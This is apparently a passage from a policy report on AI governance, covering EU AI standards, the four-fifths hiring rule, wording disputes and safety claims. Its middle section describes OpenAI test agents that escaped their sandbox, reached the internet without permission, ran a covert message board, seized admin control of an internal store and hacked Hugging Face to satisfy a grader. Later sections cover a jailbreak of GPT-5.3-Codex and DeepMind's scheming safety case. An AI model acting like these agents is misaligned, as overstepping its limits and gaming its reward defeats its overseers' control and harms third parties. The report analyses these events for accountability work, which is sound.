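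Both counts could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. If they are grouped with the corporations, industry accounts for 78 of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, or 55%. If they are counted as independents, 89 people, or 62%, are from outside the corporations. The Commission did not explain how the survey had classified them. Consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them, so outsiders can't tell which classification is fairer.

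The number of seats is a poor guide to influence. National delegations vote on the standards, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same manager. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, but they have no vote. One, the trade union confederation ETUC, receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including those for AI.

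These organisations still have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that consumer, union and small-business representatives attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, along with several non-profit groups. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, where the committee tries to reach consensus before anyone votes.

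### A dispute over the word "risk"

JTC 21, the European committee, can adopt international standards. An expert who sat on both it and the international committee said that large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European work on the same subject.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" to mean risk to an organisation, while the AI Act uses it to mean risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, if a company's hiring software unfairly rejects women, the risk might be a lawsuit, which the company could weigh against the money the software saves. The harm to the women would matter only to the extent that it caused trouble for the company.

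Other experts on the committee objected, and the Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The companies lost, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

This is encouraging evidence that the safeguards can work. But this problem was easy to identify, because the Commission could compare the international standard's meaning of risk with the Act's. If the committee sets a weak standard for accuracy, the Commission will find it harder to object, because the Act gives no figure for accuracy.

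### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission. The Observatory wanted the public to know who employs the committee's experts, which clients its consultants represent and what happens at its meetings. It also wanted membership rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission, which approves the standards, replied that it had no record of who employs the experts writing them, and CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for expert groups, which prohibit conflicts of interest, because they would exclude every company that develops AI. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names from the public.

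CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but in their own reply they pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft before the vote. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Comments on a finished draft are useful, but by then the committee has spent years settling the main questions.

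The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing approved harmonised standards. The Commission thinks the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not taken a position on drafting documents.

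Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But the decision also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later. The suggestions are not binding, but the Commission still has time to act on them because most of the remaining standards have yet to appear in the Official Journal.

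### The case for private standards

Even if all of these complaints are right, a private committee could still be better than the alternatives. Mueller and Yoo (2025) make roughly this argument in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They would like rules that are expert, democratic and quick to adapt, but point out that these aims conflict. The people who know most about a technology often have interests that differ from the public's, and the people best placed to represent the public often lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules. Democratic procedures also take time. Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards should be compared with regulation as it really is, because it is unfair to hold them to an ideal that no institution can reach.

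On that comparison they favour private standards, mainly for their expertise and speed. They accept that industry can capture a standards body and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but they think careful design and government support can reduce both problems. They also cite government failures, such as the Clipper Chip, an encryption system the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let the police read private messages. It attracted few users, and the government abandoned it after a researcher found serious flaws.

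Much of Mueller and Yoo's argument depends on competition. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers grew tired of one slow standards body, so they left and founded another.

Europe's harmonised standards face little competition from rival committees. JTC 21 is writing the texts that will bring a presumption of conformity, and a frustrated member who started another committee couldn't get the same legal benefit. The private process has not been quick, either.

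Competition also works best when the people choosing a standard suffer if it is bad. Anyone with slow Wi-Fi will notice, but an employer who buys hiring software may never learn that it rejects good applicants unfairly, and the applicants have no say in the choice. Mueller and Yoo are more convincing about the other standards they propose, such as a common format for publishing test results or reporting a flaw in a model. Developers and their customers would lose from a bad format, so they have good reason to choose well.

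### The Code of Practice

The EU used a different process for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent chairs led the drafting of a Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act until harmonised standards exist. The chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

| | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Code of Practice |
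|---|---|---|
| Who led the drafting | A committee of experts from national standards bodies | Independent chairs appointed by the AI Office |
| What the public could see | Finished drafts, at the comment stage | Successive drafts from November 2024 |
| Time taken | More than three years to the first citation | Less than a year, ending in July 2025 |
| Benefit to a company | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |

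Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Participants didn't have equal access, because developers had their own workshops with the chairs. When only the first draft existed, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that other groups were absent from these workshops.

Each side got some of what it wanted. During negotiations over the AI Act, large technology companies lobbied for the duties to fall on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on those that make them. They lost, and the Code sets out what the makers should do. But the Code is voluntary, and developers still define their own levels of acceptable risk. Civil society groups could read and criticise the drafts without joining a national standards body, but these groups had less success with the list of risks that every developer of the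 most powerful models must assess. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination. Developers must consider threats to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide whether these are serious enough to need the same treatment.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral were among those that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does.

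The Code also has gaps. One of its commitments requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for managing the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist, but it came out in October, more than a year after the Code. Until then, developers had to interpret the commitment themselves. The checklist is public, so outsiders can now criticise the interpretation as well as the original text.

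### The four-fifths rule

Government agencies can also write the measure themselves. Title VII, an American civil rights law, forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it sets no threshold for how large a disparity has to be. Four federal agencies set one in guidelines they issued in 1978. They told employers to divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact".

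If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is below 0.8. This doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still defend the test by showing that it is related to the job. The guidelines describe what kind of study would show that the test predicts performance.

The rule made discrimination much easier to detect. A regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer can do the calculation with four numbers, without seeing the questions or understanding how the employer marked the answers. The guidelines also divided the work sensibly. Public officials chose the figure of 0.8, which no experiment could have determined, and specialists in testing could study whether a particular test was any good.

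Even for paper tests, the ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If an employer hires five out of ten men and three out of ten women, the ratio is again 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The guidelines allow for this, and they also allow a smaller disparity to count if it is statistically and practically significant.

AI hiring tools cause further trouble because many of them give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same shape, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The same tool can then produce the first three results below. The last row shows a different tool, which screens out only a few applicants.

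| Employer's choice | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview half of group A | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Interview a fifth of group A | 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| Interview a twentieth of group A | 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 |
| Screen out only the weakest | 98% | 90% | 0.92 |

The first tool passes the four-fifths test only if the employer interviews many people, so the company that built it can't promise that the tool complies without knowing how each customer will use it. The second tool passes comfortably, although it rejects members of group B five times as often as members of group A.

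The guidelines also assume that a test stays the same long enough for someone to study it. A developer may update a hiring model several times a year, and each update could change who gets an interview. Developers can adjust a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 on past applicants, without making it better at finding people who can do the job.

The agencies' decision to set a number in 1978 was reasonable, but they wrote it for pencil-and-paper tests, and it needs revising. Just Security reports that neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of those agencies, has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Companies that run AI hiring tools are instead deciding for themselves what counts as a fair test.

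## Does it matter whose words are used?

OpenAI calls its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident "misaligned", and many headlines called the agents "rogue". Critics think both words draw attention away from the people who ran the test. The choice of words would matter a great deal if it changed who gets the blame or what investigators look for.

### "Rogue", "misaligned" or "hazard"?

The complaint began within days of OpenAI's announcement. The National (2026) quoted a LinkedIn post with more than 1,300 likes, whose writer had expected someone to go to prison. She wrote that the press was instead talking about "rogue" models and "not what OpenAI just did".

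Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) develop this complaint in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model has no independent intentions or knowledge and that everything it produces results from human decisions. In their view, an investigator who starts with the model's behaviour therefore risks "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which the law can hold a company accountable.

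Their best evidence is that OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the attack, which people leave out when they say only that the agents "went rogue". On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did nothing to shut it down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, the internal software store that hosted their message board. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests two days later, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

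OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a different account, saying that the leaders who handled the July alert did not realise the message board existed. If so, OpenAI failed to pass on a warning rather than knowingly accepting a danger. A court might care which of these happened, and nobody can find out by studying the model.

But "misaligned" also describes a real cause. The models pursued aims their developer did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many had already found the "flag", a piece of text that counts as the answer, but had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version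 of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

On a purely managerial account, OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox and should have stopped the test sooner. That is correct, but it leaves out the effect of training. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and network settings during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. A company that repaired its sandbox but kept training models in the same way could expect them to look for another way out. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

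OpenAI is still responsible, because its staff chose the training methods, the tasks and the rewards. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right that human decisions produced the agents. But investigators also need to consider how the agents behaved, since nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi blamed both the company and its agents, calling the episode a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in addition to the misalignment.

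"Rogue" is a less useful word because people mean different things by it. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security expert Alan Woodward rejects it on the grounds that the agent did what OpenAI asked, although it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts it if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Samuel Hammond, whose view appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, would reserve it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

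Cal Newport, a computer scientist, wrote that there was no rogue agent, only an unpredictable program built to hack and a company that ran it carelessly. Astral Codex Ten objects that "only doing what it was told" describes misalignment rather than an alternative to it. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world to do so. Newport also wrote before OpenAI published the agents' reasoning. One agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, so it is hard to maintain that the agents were simply following instructions.

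### What investigators asked

If Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right, people who talk about rogue agents will probably ask fewer questions about management. Politicians' letters to OpenAI offer a rough test. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, and Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, sent lists of questions in September. The technology news site The Decoder reported that METR had its own list for future investigations of this kind.

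| Who asked | How they described the event | Some of what they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | OpenAI's "misconduct" | What OpenAI knew, whether there had been earlier intrusions, and whether anyone had raised concerns about its testing |
| Casar | "Cybersecurity incidents" | Who had classified the models' danger level and when, and what scoring incentives the models had |
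| Blumenthal | A "rogue operation" | When the board's safety committee heard about the breaches, and why OpenAI then released a model that was harder to monitor |
| METR | Misbehaviour by AI agents | How the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people, and which training runs had reinforced the behaviour |

Blumenthal used the word "rogue" eight times, but it doesn't seem to have distracted him from asking about disclosure, the board and the decision to release a new model. Casar asked about both the company's decisions and the models' incentives, which a good investigation needs to cover.

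METR's investigation gives the critics a better example. It concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. As Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues point out, METR acknowledged that its report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident. METR's vocabulary probably didn't cause that gap, because OpenAI controlled what METR could see. But someone who read only METR's report would learn much more about the agents than about their supervisors.

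The attorneys general had the opposite problem. Their demand covers every document about the unreleased model, so it may well produce the training records, but they didn't ask what had made the agents so persistent. They also told OpenAI to stop running this kind of hacking test until it could show the tests were under control. Pausing the tests would prevent a repeat of the July accident, but a model with the same tendencies could cause trouble during another task.

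### Words with two meanings

"Misaligned" can mislead people even when the speaker uses it accurately. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) explain how in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when speakers benefit from a word that has both a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. The audience hears the broad sense, and the speaker can retreat to the narrow one if anybody objects. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting".

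To most people, "alignment" suggests that an AI system shares human values. Engineers usually measure something much narrower, such as how often people prefer a model's answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on human ratings, and raters then prefer its answers to the old model's 70% of the time. An engineer can truthfully report that the new model is better aligned with the raters' preferences. A government minister who hears that it is "better aligned" may think it has become more ethical. If the model later helps someone commit fraud, the developer can reply that it claimed only an improvement in ratings.

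LaCroix and colleagues think their criticism holds because the misunderstanding is foreseeable and companies gain from it. They don't accuse every researcher of causing it on purpose. They also observe that in the early decades of AI, when people wrote a system's rules by hand, engineers would have called a "misaligned" system's behaviour a bug.

Going back to "bug" would have a drawback, however, because the word suggests that a programmer made a mistake in a particular line of code and can correct it. Nobody wrote a line telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. They learned their habits in training, and OpenAI had to analyse large numbers of training records to work out how. "AI model hazards" isn't neutral either, because Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues define these hazards as *conventional* failures. Investigators are trying to find out, among other things, whether anything unconventional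 happened.

It is also unclear whether the word "misaligned" helps OpenAI. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. A company that wanted to play down the event could have kept calling it a "security issue", which sounds more routine. But LaCroix and colleagues argue that frightening stories about AI also create hype, and a developer may not mind if customers think its models are formidable.

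Investigators can avoid much of this trouble by describing what happened before they name it. A description such as "Agents used exposed passwords to enter another company's servers, after staff had restarted the test" doesn't depend on any theory of what went wrong.

Legislators have more reason to be careful, because a legal duty has to apply to somebody. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what a system does and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could require a named contractor to use a face-matching algorithm with stated error limits. This is good advice for a system that scores job applications, but it is harder to follow for an agent that picks its own targets, since "rank" hardly describes what OpenAI's agents did. Legislators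 can still specify which company must monitor such an agent and who must be able to switch it off.

### Do words change who people blame?

Critics of human-like language often assume that it changes how people judge AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions about losing control of AI and how well safety testing works.

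The human-like wording had little or no effect on their answers. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a change. This suggests that a text's argument matters more than whether its verbs make the AI sound human. But the main texts were neutral explainers that people read once. None described an accident, and "rogue" is a much more loaded word than "think".

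People also seem willing to blame a developer even when an AI played the leading part. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible in such cases, and judged a developer about equally whether it had ignored its test results for profit or never run the tests.

A more worrying result comes from a mock-jury study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 Americans divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. The AI's share often moved to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the system.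 This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

That could cost victims money. Suppose a juror gives the AI 30% of the fault and the victim 10%, then raises the victim's share to 20% once the AI can no longer be assigned fault. In a state that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, someone who lost $100,000 would recover at most $80,000 instead of $90,000. The study did not vary the wording, though, so it doesn't show that talk of rogue agents makes jurors blame the machine.

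There is better evidence that labels affect trust. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), people rated decisions by a system that went by different names. For one type of decision, its average trust rating was 2.5 when the researchers called it "artificial intelligence" and about 3.6 when they called it a "statistical model". The effect varied with the task. People also trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" for that type of decision, but slightly less for assigning work to employees.

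Research on other subjects also suggests that wording has modest effects. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors, cites a 2011 study in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read about a "virus" were more interested in public-health-style policies, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

The claim that the word "rogue" protects OpenAI is plausible but so far unproven. None of these experiments compared people's reactions to the same accident described as a rogue agent's doing and as a failure of safeguards. Such a study would be cheap and useful.

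### What does "safety" cover?

People have long argued about what the word "safety" means. Some use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Others include discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published in 2025, took the broad view. It covered copyright infringement, loss of privacy and environmental damage as well as biological and chemical attacks, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

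*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives a good argument for defining AI safety broadly. It finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to a model's capability, and that many incidents involved single-purpose systems. The Dutch benefits scandal fits this pattern. The algorithm was far less capable than a frontier model, and the harm it did would not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

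People who prefer the narrow meaning can reply that past incidents are a poor guide to disasters that haven't happened yet. A record of unfair hiring software, for example, would give no warning that a future model could help someone start a pandemic. The two problems also need different specialists, and a small agency that tries to cover everything may do none of it well. These are good reasons for separate teams, but they don't show that only one of the problems should be called "safety".

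The disagreement has practical consequences because "safety" has a narrow sense and a broad one. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons, find that it doesn't, and truthfully call it safe under the developer's own framework. A company that buys the model to screen job applicants may assume somebody has checked it for discrimination. Developers and regulators could prevent this misunderstanding by naming the harms they tested for.

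### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI.

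Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and that was largely true of its work on catastrophic risk. It continued to study loss of control, which isn't a security problem in the usual sense because there may be no human attacker, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. People who had hoped it would address discrimination lost more from the change.

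The American institute's remit changed more. When the Biden administration set it up, it covered risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation", and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess how American AI compares with that of foreign rivals and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, though neither task has much to do with safety in either sense.

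Between the two announcements, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argued that governments were using the language of national security to justify adopting AI faster, with lower standards of safety and security, and that this could leave the United States with unreliable systems in its critical infrastructure, which its adversaries could exploit. The institutes' record only partly supports this concern. Both kept testing models for the dangers that developers consider most severe. But ministers narrowed the official meaning of "safety" within months without passing a law, and individual rights dropped out of it in both countries, so a government's definition can be as changeable as a company's.

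### Who may call a car "self-driving"?

Governments have gone further with cars, where misunderstanding a word can be fatal. They started with the industry's vocabulary. In 2014, SAE International, an engineering association, published a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. From Level 4, the car can handle its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to take over. American federal regulators adopted the scale in 2016.

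A car's automation level depends on what its manufacturer designed the system to do, which gives the manufacturer a good deal of control over the label. Tesla sold customers a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles that it was a Level 2 system. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles began at Level 3, so Tesla avoided them.

Tesla defended "Autopilot", its name for a more basic feature, by pointing out that an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it. But pilots have training that most drivers lack. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving only their names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other system.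 A name can evidently change what people think a machine can do, though it is less clear that wording changes whom they blame.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022. In the same year, the state's legislators banned companies from naming or marketing a partly automated feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car was autonomous. A judge ruled against Tesla, and in December 2025 the department adopted the ruling and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the department dropped the threatened suspension. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". The department got much of what it wanted, but it took three and a half years, during which people kept buying and driving the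 cars.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can reserve words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them to market any other vehicle commits an offence. The government consulted in 2025 on a list of terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", and planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. A separate offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without anyone monitoring it. Without this second offence, a company could get around the list by inventing a new name.

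Like the four-fifths rule, this arrangement leaves technical questions to specialists and gives officials the public choice, in this case which words a company may use to sell a car. It depends on having a clear question, such as whether a person must watch the road and be ready to intervene. Nobody has an equally simple question for deciding whether a model is "aligned". Controlling words also has limited effect on safety, since California's ruling required Tesla to change its marketing but not its driving software.

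## What should count as a safety claim?

A company can mislead people about safety without using any word that a regulator might reserve. "Our model is safe" could mean that the model refuses most harmful requests, that it has never hurt anyone or that it is less dangerous than a competitor's. Nobody can check the statement until the company explains which of these it means. A complete safety claim has eight parts:

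- the system, including its version
- the conditions in which people use it
- the harm
- the level of harm, usually a rate
- the comparator, or what the company is comparing the system with
- the evidence
- how much confidence the evidence justifies
- what would make the company withdraw the claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements from normative ones. A developer that reports that its model refused 94% of the harmful prompts in a test is describing a result. It makes a safety claim only when it uses that result to argue that the model is safe enough to release. The argument can be bad even if the result is accurate, for example if the other 6% of prompts produced instructions for making nerve gas.

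### Waymo's 82%

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes an unusually complete claim. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. It puts its own rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate at 3.77:

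1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 0.82

Multiplying each rate by the distance gives about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for the human drivers.

Waymo measures harm by counting crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, for which the reduction was only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

The 82% figure covers narrower conditions than a passenger might assume. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), on ordinary streets and not freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy country road.

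Waymo had to make several judgements to construct the comparator. It started with police records of crashes in the same cities and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raised the human rate, because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 and the reduction to about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo must report its own injury crashes, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit these cities. Airbag deployments are a useful check, because Waymo made no adjustment for unreported crashes there and still found 82% fewer.

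Waymo also publishes 95% confidence intervals. As a rough guide, chance could move a count of 182 crashes by about 26 in either direction, which puts the reduction between 80% and 85%. The unadjusted figure of 74% is well outside that range, so doubts about the human crash rate matter more than chance, and a reader who looks only at the statistical interval will be too confident.

Waymo's evidence comes from crash reports that federal regulators require, and it lists the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes serious enough to report to the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer crashes across four cities from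 2021 to 2024, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo and the institute studied different years and harms, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't mean that either is wrong.

Waymo's claim is least precise about which system it covers. The miles go back years, so the figure is an average over many versions of the software. Suppose a faulty update doubled the injury rate for the next five million miles. It would add only three or four crashes to the expected total, and the headline figure would still be 82%. Waymo recalculates the figure as new reports arrive, but a cumulative average would be slow to show that the cars had become more dangerous. It would help if Waymo published the rate for the latest version separately and stated the rate at which it would stop making the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that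 auditors of AI companies list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

### Rewriting a vague claim

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards against criminal hacking sufficiently minimised the risk. The statement identifies the system, but a reader can't tell how much risk remained or what result would have changed the group's finding.

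| Part | Waymo's claim | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless cars, all versions to June 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex with its safeguards |
| Conditions | Ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas | Release to customers |
| Harm | Crashes that hurt anyone | Severe harm from cyberattacks |
| Level | 0.67 per million miles | Sufficiently low |
| Comparator | Average human drivers in the same areas | None |
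| Evidence | Federal crash reports | Tests of the safeguards |
| Confidence | 95% intervals | None given |
| Withdrawal | Regular recalculation, no automatic trigger | None given |

With invented limits, a testable version might read as follows:

> With the safeguards in place on 5 February 2026, a skilled tester who spends 40 hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex will get usable answers to at most 5% of a fixed list of prohibited hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. If anyone does better, OpenAI will restrict access until it has fixed the weakness.

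The UK's AI Security Institute would probably have refuted this version before the release, since the jailbreak it found in about ten hours worked on far more than 5% of prohibited requests. The same result did not refute OpenAI's actual statement because nobody had defined "sufficiently".

OpenAI could fairly reply that it also relied on catching people who used jailbreaks. It would then need a second claim, for example that it blocks 95% of those accounts before they obtain a working attack, and evidence of how many it catches and how fast. The two claims together still would not show how much harm the model adds. To show that, OpenAI would need to compare what criminals can do with the model to what the same criminals could do with other tools.

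Some of the missing evidence would be dangerous to publish. A list of working jailbreaks, for example, would help criminals. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a sensible rule for research papers. Researchers would normally publish their evidence, but could show dangerous material to confidential reviewers instead. If even those reviewers couldn't see it, the researchers would have to weaken their claim, and could not use the evidence to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. Developers could follow the same rule in system cards.

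### Claim, argument and evidence

Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide whether its cars are ready for the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace, carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them.

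The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it can fail even when the evidence is sound. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In outline, it runs as follows:

- **Claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when people use it inside the company.
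- **Argument:** To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- **Evidence:** The model's results on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

If a model needs both abilities and lacks one, the conclusion follows. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the safety case's clarity but disputes that severe harm requires such stealth. Software faults have caused disasters without anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions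 of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

These accidents bear on Google DeepMind's claim, even though that claim was about scheming, because a scheming model might make one equally damaging change on purpose and would have to escape notice only once. No test of stealth could fill that gap in the argument.

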